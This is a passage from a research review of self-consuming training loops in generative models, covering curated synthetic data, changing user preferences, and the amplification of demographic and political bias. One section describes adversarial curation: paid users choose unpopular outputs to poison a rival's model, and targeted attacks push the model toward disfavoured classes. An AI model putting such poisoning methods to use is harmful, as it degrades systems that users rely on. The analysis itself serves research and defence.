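In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) instead studied two groups with separate rewards. In each comparison, a member of the first group chooses with probability q and a member of the second with probability 1 − q. When the first group's favourites become rare, its members face many outputs they dislike, so each favourite that appears gets a larger boost. This tends to keep both kinds of output in the training loop. If the groups' favourites are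 different enough, the first group's share of the output approaches q, even without reference data.

The kind of output a small group prefers can still disappear if the preference is mild. In an illustrative case with two kinds of output and many candidates, each group prefers its own kind at odds of E to 1 in a direct comparison. The minority's kind survives only if E is greater than (1 − q)/q, where q is here the minority's share of choices. A group that makes 10% of the choices therefore needs odds above 9 to 1. If a group makes 20% of the choices and has odds of exactly 9 to 1, its preferred kind ends up as only 12.5% of the output.

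Falahati and colleagues found a similar pattern with CIFAR-10, using the setup of Ferbach and colleagues but rewarding different classes in different comparisons. With one preference, the entropy of the classes fell to 0.032, equivalent to about one class in use. Two equally frequent preferences gave 1.098, or about three classes, and five gave 1.687, or between five and six. When two preferences decided 40% and 60% of the comparisons, entropy was 0.791, but at 30% and 70% it was only 0.036, so the less frequent preference did almost nothing to preserve variety. In a separate experiment with GPT-2, the two groups wanted texts of different lengths, and the model kept a wider range of lengths when their targets were further apart.

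Falahati and colleagues describe the mixture as fair because, in an idealised case, it equals a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard way of dividing gains between parties. That solution takes q as given, so if one group is overrepresented among the people who rate outputs, its weight in the bargain is too large from the start. Falahati and colleagues also assume that each group's tastes are fixed, whereas in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), exposure to outputs can change them.

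### Curation by adversaries

Some users may select outputs in order to damage the model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to choose unpopular outputs on a rival's platform. Let φ be the share of choices that malicious users make, and s the reward they act on. With many candidates, Wei and Zhang's update rule implies that the average of e^r for ordinary users changes in one round by

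(1 − φ) · Var[e^r]/E[e^r] + φ · Cov[e^r, e^s]/E[e^s].

The first term is the usual gain from selection. The second depends on the covariance between the two rewards. If malicious users choose by a trait unrelated to what ordinary users like, the covariance is zero and they only slow the improvement. They can reverse it if they reliably choose what ordinary users dislike.

Attackers who always choose the same way have more influence than their share of the choices. In the soft-lighting example, if 20% of the choices come from people who always take an ordinary picture, soft-lit pictures level off at 49% instead of approaching 100%, because the people making the other choices only mildly prefer soft lighting. A few sincere users with a very strong preference would have the same effect.

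Wei and Zhang tested attacks on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, with rewards from 10 for aeroplanes down to 1 for the least favoured class. The attacks reversed 20% of the recorded preferences between pairs of images. When an attack targeted the most damaging pairs, the model came to produce mainly the least favoured classes. When it reversed pairs at random, the results varied widely between runs, although in the run that Wei and Zhang describe in detail the model still produced a reasonable share of the favourites. After a single round, the average reward was 6.4 without an attack and between 5.5 and 5.6 with the targeted methods. An even mix of the ten classes would score 5.5, so one round of attack roughly cancelled the users' preferences, and reversing them took repeated rounds. Image quality did not fall noticeably.

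Real data did not restore the users' preferences, and Wei and Zhang conclude that limited real data fail as a defence. That is fair if the aim is to please users, but real data did bring the class proportions closer to those of the original photos, which reduces bias measured against that baseline. Removing unusual raters is a riskier defence. As Wei and Zhang warn, it may also discard the sincere preferences of minorities, and their attack includes a penalty that makes the altered preferences harder to recognise as unusual.

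### Filters that accept or reject

Automatic filters usually accept or reject each output instead of choosing the best of several. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses such a filter in linear regression. The *verifier*, which could be a person or a stronger model, has its own estimate of the correct relationship and accepts examples that are close enough to that estimate. The model's outputs scatter around its current estimate, and the filter rejects more of those on the side away from the verifier's estimate. The accepted examples are therefore closer to the verifier's estimate on average, and so is the next model, which is trained on them.

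At first this can make the model more accurate, because the filter removes noisy examples. In one experiment, a generator of handwritten digits began with only 500 real images. After 40 rounds of filtered retraining it produced much clearer digits, whereas without the filter its output degenerated. But in the long run the regression model converges to the verifier's estimate, including any bias in it, so the early gains level off and may reverse. Yi and colleagues report that experiments with digits and with SmolLM2-135M, a small language model that they fine-tuned to summarise news, agreed with the theory.

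The filter's strictness affects the speed of convergence but not its endpoint. If a quality filter scores informal writing slightly too low, relaxing its threshold would only delay the loss of that writing, at least if language models behave like the regression model. To prevent the loss, the developer would have to correct the scores or add reference data that has not passed through the filter.

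## Loops with changing users and several models

A chatbot that serves one group of users badly may lose them, and a company that trains on its users' queries then has less data from that group. The next model may serve the group even worse. This can happen even if the model copies its data perfectly and nobody selects among its outputs, because the bias comes from which users are asking. Suppose a poorly served group makes up 40% of users, and 90% of its members stay in each generation, compared with 95% of everyone else. If no new users join, the group's share falls to 28% after ten generations.

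### Users who leave

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, combine this feedback with training on model outputs. *Performative* here means that using a model changes the data it later learns from. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks, each with one group that shrinks.

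| Task | Shrinking group | Its share of prompts | Bias statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing news articles | Left-leaning articles | 40% to 22% over three generations | Share of continuations that lean right |
| Judging texts | Creative writing | 20% to 0% over five generations | Preference for non-creative qualities |
| Mathematics | Olympiad problems | 40% to 20% over five generations | Accuracy gap between school and olympiad problems |

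No real users took part. A fixed schedule reduced the group's share in every generation, regardless of how well the model served it. The experiments therefore show what happens to a model when a group leaves, but not whether poor service makes the group leave.

For the news task, each model continued 1,000 human-written articles, half from each political side, and a classifier labelled the continuations as left- or right-leaning. About 50% of an unbiased model's continuations would be left-leaning. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where the left-leaning share shrinks in every row.

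| Training | Text | First model | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | Human | 56% | 60% |
| Continued | Model-written | 56% | 71% |
| Fresh start | Human | 56% | 61% |
| Fresh start | Model-written | 56% | 65% |

Model-written text increased the lean by about 12 points under continued training and by 4 under fresh starts. With model-written text, fluency also fell, and accuracy on a standard knowledge test dropped from 58% to about 57%.

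Wang and colleagues conclude that the shrinking group speeds up the growth of bias under continued training, but one of their controls casts doubt on this. With Llama 2 7B, the lean rose from 58% to 74.0% when the left-leaning share shrank and to 74.6% when it stayed at 40%. An ordinary loop that reused the same prompts reached only 70.6%. The shrinking loop and the fixed-share control both used fresh prompts in each generation, which may explain why they rose further than the ordinary loop. When the left-leaning share started at 20%, the shrinking loop ended at 69.3%, compared with 67.8% for the control, but this 1.5-point gap is close to the sampling error alone, which is about 1.4 points with 1,000 test articles.

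The preference for non-creative qualities also grew faster in the performative loop. The size of this effect is hard to judge because the raw scores all lay between 0.4 and 0.6, and Wang and colleagues stretched them to a wider scale before plotting.

In mathematics, the bias fell mainly because the models got worse at solving problems. For example, if accuracy drops from 80% to 50% on school problems and from 40% to 25% on olympiad problems, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 25, although both groups of users are worse off. The shrinking share of hard problems slowed the decline for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and accelerated it for one with 7 billion. In a real loop, some of the poorly served users might also stay because the gap had narrowed, but the fixed schedule did not allow for this.

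The proposed remedy has the model write at least four responses to each prompt and scores them for fluency and for similarity to the original human text. It also takes more responses to the shrinking group's prompts, which raises that group's share of the training data. The remedy limited the lean on the news task better than the four alternatives did, but accumulation worked best on the preference task. The similarity score requires a human continuation of every prompt, and a developer who has those continuations could train on them instead.

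A preliminary experiment with DPO suggests that the training method matters too. When the preferred response in each pair was the more fluent one, the lean in the performative loop with continued training fell from 63% to 61%, and fluency improved.

### Preferences that follow the output

Users who stay may also come to like what the model shows them. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which opinionated writing assistants shifted people's views. They model the process with two updates per generation. The first is Ferbach and colleagues' selection rule with reference data mixed in:

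p(t+1) = (1 − c) · p_ref + c · p(t) · H,

where c is the curated share of the training data, p_ref the reference distribution, and H the boost from selection. The second moves users' preferences toward the new model's average output:

w(t+1) = (1 − β) · w(t) + β · m(t+1).

Here w is a list of numbers for how much users like each feature, m is the average of those features in the new model's outputs, and β is how fast preferences change. The reward for an output is how well its features match w. τ sets how strongly users act on differences in reward, so with many candidates, a reward advantage of d multiplies an output's odds by e^(τd) in each generation.

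An early lead in a generator's output can overturn what users originally wanted. Suppose a generator draws only aeroplanes and cats, with τ = 5 and β = 0.1. Users start with a slight preference for aeroplanes (d = 0.1), but 90% of the first pictures show cats. If preferences stayed fixed, aeroplanes would make up 94% of the pictures after ten generations. If preferences change, the share of aeroplanes rises from 10% to 17% in two generations, but by then users have seen so many cats that they prefer them. After six generations, fewer than 1% of the pictures show aeroplanes. If the generator had started with equal numbers of both, aeroplanes would have come to dominate.

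Wei and colleagues prove that when all the data are curated and synthetic, any output with distinct features can take over permanently if it starts far enough ahead. For outputs with no features in common, the theorem applies only if one of them already makes up more than seven-eighths of the total and users' preferences lie close to it. The theorem therefore does not show that every small advantage grows into a near-monopoly.

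Because preferences follow the output, reference data that stabilise the output also stabilise preferences. Suppose the reference data in the example with aeroplanes and cats contain equal numbers of both. The loop then has a single equilibrium, an even split, if the curated share is at most 2/(2 + τ), or 29%. With 50% curated data, it can settle at 73% aeroplanes or 73% cats, depending on where it started. If preferences were fixed, even a small amount of reference data would leave only one equilibrium, so changing preferences make a loop harder to stabilise.

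The general theorem shows that all starting points lead to the same equilibrium if the share of curated data, c, is small enough, but its condition is much stricter than the one in this example. At τ = 5, it allows less than one curated example in ten billion, and even at τ = 1, curated data must stay below 0.3%. These limits come from worst-case estimates, and real loops probably need far less reference data than the limits imply.

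Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds with τ set to 5 and measured the features with a classifier. When the generator was trained only on curated outputs and users initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% of the images. Cats took over when users initially preferred cats. With 90% reference data, both runs stayed close to an even mix of the ten classes. GPT-2 trained on news texts behaved similarly, with sports reaching over 90% of its output in ten rounds.

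These runs barely test the effect of changing users, because β was only 0.01. At that speed, at least 82% of the original preference remains after 20 rounds, so the theory of fixed preferences predicts the same winners. When β was 0.3, aeroplanes took over more slowly. The model's early outputs were still varied, so they diluted users' preference for aeroplanes before the growing share of aeroplanes restored it. People who adapt quickly to a varied model can therefore delay its collapse. The model of user preferences leaves out boredom, which could push preferences away from whatever is common.

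Developers can protect particular outputs by choosing reference data to favor them. In one run, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output. When evenly mixed reference data made up 50% of the training set, each of the four kept 6% to 8%, just below the target. A reference set designed to meet the target kept all four above 8% while making up only 33% of the training data, at a slightly higher total cost. But 97% of its images showed these four classes, and none showed birds, cats, deer or dogs. The method protects the minorities the developer lists but may speed up the loss of others.

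### Beliefs that return as evidence

Beliefs can harden in a similar way if people treat a model's answer as independent evidence when the answer partly repeats what they told the model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this feedback entrenches existing beliefs, including false ones, and reduces diversity. It supports this with a formal model, simulations in which language models stand in for people, and records of real GPT use.

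In a simple example, ten people each estimate a quantity from one observation of their own. A model reports the average of their estimates, and each person gives that report as much weight as everything they already believe. In every round, disagreement halves and confidence doubles, while the average stays the same. After ten rounds, each person is as confident as if they had made 1,024 observations, although the group has made only ten. A new observation would then move a person's belief only about a thousandth of the way toward it. Any error in the average belief has therefore become very hard to correct, even though the average shows no amplification.

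Qiu and colleagues found sudden and lasting drops in diversity in the usage records after the release of new GPT versions. This fits their hypothesis but is weak evidence for a loop. A new version can attract different users or encourage different tasks, such as more programming, which would narrow the range of conversations without changing anyone's beliefs. A drop right after a release could show that the new model affects its users, but a full loop also requires a later model to train on what those users write. Randomly assigning people to model versions would isolate the model's effect on users, and varying whether their later writing enters the training data would test that writing's effect on the later model.

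### Models that share a data pool

When several models train on the same pool of outputs, their errors can cancel out or add up. Suppose two models train on the same 20% of human data in each generation, and the other 80% is an equal mixture of both models' outputs. If each model adds an error of 2 percentage points in the same direction in each generation, both end up 10 points from the human data, as they would alone. If the errors point in opposite directions, they cancel in the pool, and each model ends up only 2 points away. Sharing thus reduces the biases peculiar to one model but not those that all models share.

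Many real models probably share biases because their training data overlap. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) lists GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi as models trained on parts of Common Crawl. The models also contribute unequally to the web. The paper cites a January 2025 market estimate that ChatGPT had 340 million of the roughly 430 million monthly users across four chatbots. If model outputs on the web followed those proportions, they would mostly reflect ChatGPT's tendencies.

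To see what models gain from sharing data, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on science questions and another on school mathematics. Both also trained on the same collection of books. For 15 generations, each model's training set combined its original human data with text that both models had generated. The table shows results for three proportions of generated text. Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. Similarity has a maximum of 1, which means that the texts have the same meaning.

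| Generated share | Maths model's loss on maths | Science model's loss on maths | Similarity of the two models' book text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 → 1.2 | 2.0 → 2.5 | 0.50 → 0.59 |
| Half | 1.2 → 1.3 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 0.50 → 0.64 |
| All | 1.2 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 0.50 → 0.58 |

When half the data was generated, the science model learned much of the maths without training on the human answers, and the maths model lost little of its own skill. The maths model also improved on science. Experiments with three models gave similar results. However, the science and maths models also became more alike. The similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, whereas it fell slightly when they shared no outputs.

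Some of this similarity is harmless, since two models that both learn to solve a problem will give similar answers. The book text is a better test of lost variety, and sharing outputs made much less difference there. Similarity rose by 0.09 even without generated text, because both models kept training on the same books, so shared human data can also make models alike. It rose by 0.14 with half generated text and by 0.08 with only generated text. Vu and colleagues did not measure social or political bias. Each model also wrote its share of the pool by completing prompts from its own subject, which kept the two contributions distinct, whereas chatbots on the web answer many of the same questions.

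Wang and colleagues measured bias in Qwen2.5-1.5B after training it on news continuations written partly by itself and partly by Llama 3.1 8B. When Qwen wrote half of the text, the right-leaning share of its output rose from 62% to 72% over three generations of continued training. When it wrote only a fifth, the share rose from 60% to 70% in the first generation and then fell to 67%. Wang and colleagues describe this as the absence of an increasing trend. Llama's text did stop the bias from growing after the first generation, but the final share was still above the initial 60%.

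### When curation backfires

Curation can also affect models whose users had no part in it. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that each train on real data, raw outputs and outputs that people have selected. Some of the outputs come from the other model. They prove that the pair settles at a single stable point if both models use enough real data, under assumptions that large neural networks do not satisfy. They then ask how this point moves if one model trains on slightly more curated data.

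Whether more curation increases users' satisfaction with a model depends on the direction in which the curated data shift the model, the direction its users would prefer, and how the coupled system responds to the shift. More curation can reduce their satisfaction in two ways. The curated data may include outputs that the other model's users chose for different reasons, or the data may shift the model in a direction its own users would like, but the interaction between the models then reverses the shift.

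Suppose users of a chatbot select warm answers, which also tend to be long, so that selection directly adds one unit of warmth and two of length. A second model rewrites the answers in a plainer style, removing 0.8 units of warmth for each unit of length, and its rewrites return to the chatbot's training data. The chatbot's warmth then settles 0.6 units below where it would have been without curation (1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6). Although users always chose warm answers, the added length led the second model to remove more warmth than their selection added.

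Zhang and colleagues give their own example of such a reversal, with one model that writes captions and another that draws images. The example is less convincing because the system never settles. Each exchange between the models multiplies one component of the system's state by about −1.64, so the loop moves ever further from the equilibrium at which Zhang and colleagues calculate the reversal.

Zhang and colleagues' simulation with simple statistical models provides better evidence. Curating one model improved both when they influenced each other weakly. When the influence was strong, curation still helped the curated model but made the other less satisfactory to its own users. The researchers also tested image generators, with one group of users preferring warm colours and the other cool ones, and small language models that summarised or paraphrased text. They report that more curation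 did not always improve alignment in these tests either.

Real data limit the possible damage. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the share of real data is high enough, users' average reward differs from what it would be with only real data by at most an amount proportional to the synthetic share. But average reward, like average test error, can hide a much larger loss for a small group.

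## Demographic bias in repeated training

Two studies of image models from early 2024 reached seemingly conflicting results, mostly because their designs differed. One, subtitled "Training on Synthetic Data Amplifies Bias", ran chains of up to 40 generations, most of them without human data. The other found no uniform growth in bias as generated images replaced real ones, but it replaced images only once and kept the human captions. Later researchers studied language models, where the evidence for amplification is stronger but still comes from small experiments.

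### Chains of image models

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained models in two kinds of chain. In one, each image classifier learned from labels that the previous classifier had given to generated pictures. In the other, each image generator also learned from the previous generator's pictures. They used two datasets of digits, with colour standing in for a demographic group, and two datasets of faces, CelebA and FairFace. One of their measures was the *equalised-odds difference*, which is the gap between groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger. It ranges from 0 to 1, with 0 meaning that both rates are the same across groups.

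In the classifier chains on digits, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations, and the equalised-odds difference grew by about 0.2 on one of the two datasets. It also grew by 0.2 on FairFace, where the classifiers predicted gender. But the face results are weak evidence of how a working classifier would change, because the first FairFace classifier was right only 57% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the CelebA classifiers performed close to chance from the start.

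The generator chains lost variety in ways that were hard to predict. On CelebA, the minority gender group disappeared from the generated faces. On one digit set, the images converged on a shape like an 8, so digits of 5 and above came to dominate, but both colours remained. FairFace images deteriorated badly but kept their balance of groups.

Wyllie and colleagues also scored each classifier against the previous classifier's labels instead of the original data. By that standard, the classifiers were almost 100% accurate and almost perfectly fair. A developer who tests new models against an older model's labels could miss the decline.

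Their remedy, STAR, uses the same feedback to help disadvantaged groups. To fill a training batch of 100, it draws 125 examples and tries to take equal numbers from each combination of group and label. Random examples fill any remaining places. Suppose there are four combinations, and one of them, a disadvantaged group with the favourable label, makes up only 5% of examples. The 125 examples contain an average of 6.25 of these, and all of them enter the batch, which raises their share to 6.25%. If each model copies its data exactly, the share passes 15% after five generations and reaches the target of 25% after eight.

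Resampling reduced unfairness in the classifier chains on three of the four datasets. It failed on FairFace because the first generator produced too few faces from six of the seven racial groups, and increasing a near-zero share by a quarter leaves it near zero. On one digit set, the equalised-odds difference rose again after generation 15, even though favourable predictions became more evenly spread between the groups. That measure is calculated against the original labels, so a deliberate departure from them counts as an error.

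Wyllie and colleagues found that resampling in generator chains usually worked better when they applied it to the generators than when they applied it only to the classifiers. But resampling a small group's examples more often also exposes that group to more copying errors. In another test, half of the training data were real, and the real half contained fewer examples from groups that the classifier treated badly, as would happen if poorly served users left. The real data slowed the decline, and resampling had a smaller effect.

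### Replacing photos once

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced between 20% and 100% of the images in two collections of captioned photos. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to generate the replacements from the original captions. They then trained OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and two models that write captions.

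As the share of generated training data rose, OpenCLIP's accuracy at finding the right picture became more equal between men and women but less equal between age groups. The gap between lighter and darker skin tones stayed the same. Half of the OpenCLIP comparisons showed no clear trend. Chen and colleagues also measured how much more easily a classifier could guess a person's skin tone from the captioning models' captions than from human ones, after hiding any words that stated it. This score rose from 1.1 to 3.1 for one captioning model but began and ended at 2.2 for the other.

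Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixed results. First, the original photos were already heavily skewed, so generated images with a similar skew would change little. One annotated sample had 3,166 images of people with lighter skin and 318 of people with darker skin. Second, Stable Diffusion often blurred faces, which made gender and age harder to learn. Chen and colleagues warn that better generators could remove this accidental protection.

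They never trained a new image generator on the generated pictures, so the experiment covers one training step, not a loop. The human captions also kept the mix of subjects fairly stable. The findings are therefore compatible with those of Wyllie and colleagues. Later that year, *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) studied image classifiers trained over several generations. Its results also varied with the dataset, the type of classifier and the quality of the generator.

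### Fine-tuning a model on its own biased text

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write biased text, then fine-tuned the same model on a mixture of that text and human data. The generated text made up 5% to 50% of the mixture. They prompted the model for six kinds of bias. For example, some prompts compared groups directly, while others signalled a person's group only through a name.

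The gender experiments used 3,600 biographies from six professions. At every share of biased text, the model became better at identifying the professions of men and worse at identifying those of women. The salaries it recommended rose for both, but usually more for men. In a hiring test, the largest disparities came from model-written text generated with a neutral prompt, which neither asked for gender bias nor balanced the genders.

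The results were less uniform when Li and colleagues compared Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures. The model became worse at detecting misogyny and homophobia, but with 10% and 20% biased text it generally improved on tasks less directly related to the bias, such as detecting hate speech. Negative adjectives in its stories became rarer for Spanish culture, but more common for Arabic culture once biased text reached 20%. When Li and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, the disparities in the hiring test grew and performance eventually fell for the majority group too.

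They tried three remedies:

- a marker before each synthetic example to warn of possible bias;
- masks in place of words that identify a group;
- a training penalty that pulls the distribution of generated text toward that of human text.

The effects varied with the task and the type of bias, and no remedy worked in every case. Most of the training text was generated by prompting for bias, so the experiments are better evidence of how readily a model absorbs biased text than of how much bias ordinary training on a model's own outputs would add.

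### Five rounds of biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on its own outputs. They first trained it on 27,752 human biographies, divided evenly among 28 professions. The model then wrote a new set of biographies, which replaced the old set as training data, and the process continued for five rounds.

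They compared two ways of producing the text. In *seeded* generation, the model completed a human biography from its first 30 tokens, so it wrote about 52% of the average text. In *few-shot* generation, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human examples from the same profession. They ran each version both with continued training and with fresh starts.

To measure bias, they had each model read human biographies that it had not trained on. For each one, it chose between the correct profession and a fixed alternative, such as paralegal for an attorney. If a model recognises 90% of male attorneys and 60% of female ones, the difference for attorneys is 30 percentage points. The *equal-opportunity gap* combines these differences across all 28 professions:

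gap = √[ (1/28) Σ (men's recognition rate − women's recognition rate)² ].

Squaring stops differences in opposite directions from cancelling out, but it also gives extra weight to the professions with the largest differences.

The gap was 10.32 before any training on biographies and 13.18 after training on the human-written ones. Round 0 in the table is the model after that training. Each cell gives the gap, then the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. The human-text column comes from a control run that kept training on the original biographies.

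| Round | Human text, continued | Seeded, continued | Few-shot, continued | Seeded, fresh start | Few-shot, fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 | 13.18 / 42.14 |
| 1 | 12.57 / 40.31 | 15.84 / 41.97 | 16.36 / 40.55 | 17.51 / 42.16 | 16.39 / 41.49 |
| 2 | 11.31 / 38.19 | 15.37 / 39.54 | 18.82 / 38.80 | 17.40 / 40.26 | 16.44 / 40.68 |
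| 3 | 12.44 / 36.29 | 15.90 / 35.54 | 15.64 / 29.23 | 14.15 / 39.94 | 18.15 / 39.83 |
| 4 | 12.57 / 34.57 | 20.37 / 33.82 | 13.93 / 26.85 | 18.34 / 39.27 | 19.66 / 39.42 |
| 5 | – | 19.38 / 32.08 | 13.45 / 24.63 | 17.92 / 39.14 | 18.90 / 37.31 |

All 20 models trained on synthetic biographies had a larger gap than the round 0 model, while further training on human text never increased it. This is good evidence that the synthetic text widened the gap. Changes from one round to the next are much less reliable, because the figures have no error estimates. For example, with seeded text and fresh starts, the gap fell by more than three points in round 3 and rose by more than four in round 4.

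It is less clear that the gap keeps growing across generations. With seeded text and fresh starts, nearly all of the increase came in the first round. Most of the gender amplification in the imSitu loop was also present in the first model. The best evidence of continuing growth comes from few-shot text with fresh starts, where the gap rose from 16.39 to 19.66 over four rounds before it dipped.

With few-shot text and continued training, the gap peaked at 18.82 and ended at 13.45. The model had not become fair in any useful sense, because its accuracy at choosing professions had fallen from 80% to 72% and its MMLU score was no better than guessing. In the mathematics experiments of Wang and colleagues, the gap also narrowed while the model got worse at its task.

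### Attorneys and nurses

With seeded text and continued training, attorneys and nurses alone account for about two-thirds of the rise in the average squared difference. The model initially recognised male attorneys 20.5 points more often than female ones, and after five rounds the difference was 49 points. For nurses, the advantage of women grew from 9 to 43 points. The wrong answer was always "paralegal" for attorneys and "physician" for nurses, which matches familiar stereotypes about status.

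The difference between men and women grew in 20 of the 28 professions. Proskurina and colleagues also list interior designers as an example of amplification, but that difference rose from 30 to 49 points in favour of women by the fourth round and then fell to 21, below where it began.

Human text made up nearly half of each seeded biography but did not prevent the increase. In the mixed loops in the theory, human examples show the model what people write, but here the model received the same human openings in every round and never the human endings. If an opening identifies an attorney as a woman, the model still has to generate the rest of her biography from its own associations. The share of human words can therefore overstate how much human data corrects a loop.

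The sampling temperature of 0.9 may also have contributed, since it enlarges a lean near an even split by about 11% per generation.

### Whether fairness worsens before quality

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. They call this *fairness collapse* and propose it as an early warning. Part of their evidence is that perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 with seeded text and continued training, even as the gap grew. But they measured perplexity on each round's training data. Model-written text is often more predictable than human text, so a lower value does not mean that the model predicts human writing better. Perplexity also fell to 12.01 in the human-text control, where the model saw the same biographies repeatedly.

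They also describe the fall in MMLU from 42.14 to 32.08 as gradual, though it is a loss of almost a quarter of the score. Most of that loss came before the fourth round, when the gap rose the most. On these figures alone, it would be hard to say that fairness failed before MMLU performance did.

The control run supports their claim better. After four further rounds on human text, its MMLU score fell to 34.57, almost as low as the 33.82 for seeded text after as many rounds. Most of that loss therefore comes from repeated training on a narrow set of biographies, not from synthetic text. In the first two rounds, both continued runs on synthetic text matched or beat the control on MMLU, but their gaps were 3 to 8 points larger. The additional damage to general knowledge appeared only in round 3, when the run on few-shot text scored 7 points below the control.

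In this experiment, a test of gender bias detected the effect of synthetic text before a test of general knowledge did. The quality of the text itself may already have declined by then. In the one example that Proskurina and colleagues trace through all five rounds, the first continuation already ends with stray material from a website, including "Read more on Last.fm". Perplexity on unseen human biographies would have been a fairer test of quality, and it might have worsened as early as the bias measure did.

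Other measures of bias also gave mixed results. With seeded text and continued training, the score on SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different groups, doubled from 0.509 to 1.020. On CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one, the model's preference for the stereotype rose from 57.8% to 61.3% after one round but ended at 55.6%. A third measure compares how predictable men's and women's biographies are to the model. It changed about as much in the human-text control as with synthetic text, so training on synthetic text probably did not cause the change.

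The account of the fresh starts is also inconsistent. According to the text, each run began from the base model, but the diagram marks the starting model with the symbol for the one already trained on human biographies. The results do not resolve this, because they differ by type of text. After one round of few-shot text, the measure of predictability was identical for continued training and fresh starts, as if both had begun from the human-trained model. With seeded text, the two already differed after one round. The gap exceeds the control's whichever starting model was used, but the inconsistency makes the comparison between fresh starts and continued training less certain.

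### A loop without training

*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* reports that gender bias in generated text moved toward a common level. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2b-it 50 initial prompts, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities, and had it write five new prompts from each. Three generations produced 6,250 prompts. The researchers did not update the model's weights, so the experiment shows how a fixed model changes text over repeated generations, but not whether training on that text would strengthen the model's own bias.

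Even the common level of bias is uncertain. One measure counted the prompts whose *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, were much closer to one gender's typical occupations than to the other's. Another counted stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs among the prompts that mentioned gender.

| Intended starting bias | Embedding measure | Pronoun measure |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 → 0.109 | 0.200 → 0.342 |
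| Medium | 0.180 → 0.134 | 0.467 → 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 → 0.203 | 0.542 → 0.535 |

The researchers estimated the common level at 0.11 to 0.13, based on the embedding measure. Runs that started with high bias were still well above that range after three generations. On the pronoun measure, any common level would have to be much higher, perhaps above 0.5. The starting value of 0.080 corresponds to four of the 50 initial prompts, so choosing one or two prompts differently could have erased the reported rise.

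The researchers also tested a remedy that added a gender-swapped version of each gendered prompt, such as "male nurse" or "female engineer". They measured its effect with another bias score, taken from small classifiers trained on the generated prompts, which fell by 91% on average. That score is the difference between the predicted probabilities of male and female associations, so adding equal numbers of male and female prompts would lower it almost automatically. Without the remedy, the score was lowest for the prompts with the highest starting bias, so it is a doubtful measure of stereotyping. A filter that removed strongly stereotyped prompts was less reliable than the remedy and nearly doubled the score in the medium case.

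### Comparing successive commercial models

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji make a much broader claim about commercial models in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (July 2026). They argue that people adopt a model's biases, make biased decisions, and leave records of those decisions in the data for the next model, so "each new model embodies these distortions more deeply than the last".

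There is evidence that a model's bias can influence people's decisions. In hiring experiments cited in the commentary, people who worked with a moderately biased system followed its racial preferences almost exactly. The commentary also cites studies that found stronger biases in later models, particularly on indirect tests that don't name a social group. But it includes no experiment of its own, and none of this evidence traces a bias from one model's outputs, through people's decisions, into another model's training data.

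Successive commercial models differ in much more than their share of synthetic data. A new release may also be larger, draw on different sources, and go through different preference training. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also offer another explanation for the trend. They argue that preference training teaches models to avoid openly biased statements but leaves hidden associations in place, and that these grow as models become larger. This could make later models more biased even if their training data contained no model-written text. One of the cited studies, on racial bias in response to dialect, appeared in 2024, so the models it tested probably learned mainly from text that predated the rapid growth of AI writing on the web.

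Suppose a score for hidden bias rises from 20 in one release to 26 in the next. To attribute the rise to a self-consuming loop, a developer would have to retrain the new model at the same size, with the same methods and amount of data, but with human text in place of the model-written text. If that version scored 25, the loop would explain only one of the six points.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask companies to keep old models available, disclose their data sources, and give researchers access to models saved at successive stages of training. Saved models would help separate the effects of pre-training from those of preference training, but isolating the effect of synthetic text within either stage would require matched training runs, which only a developer could afford at commercial scale.

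## Political lean in repeated training on news text

GPT-2 produced increasingly right-leaning news text when researchers repeatedly trained it on its own output, even though the original human articles were politically balanced. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present this as evidence that such training can strengthen a political bias independently of model collapse. In a later experiment with politicians' tweets, most training chains moved toward neutral text instead.

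### Ten generations of GPT-2

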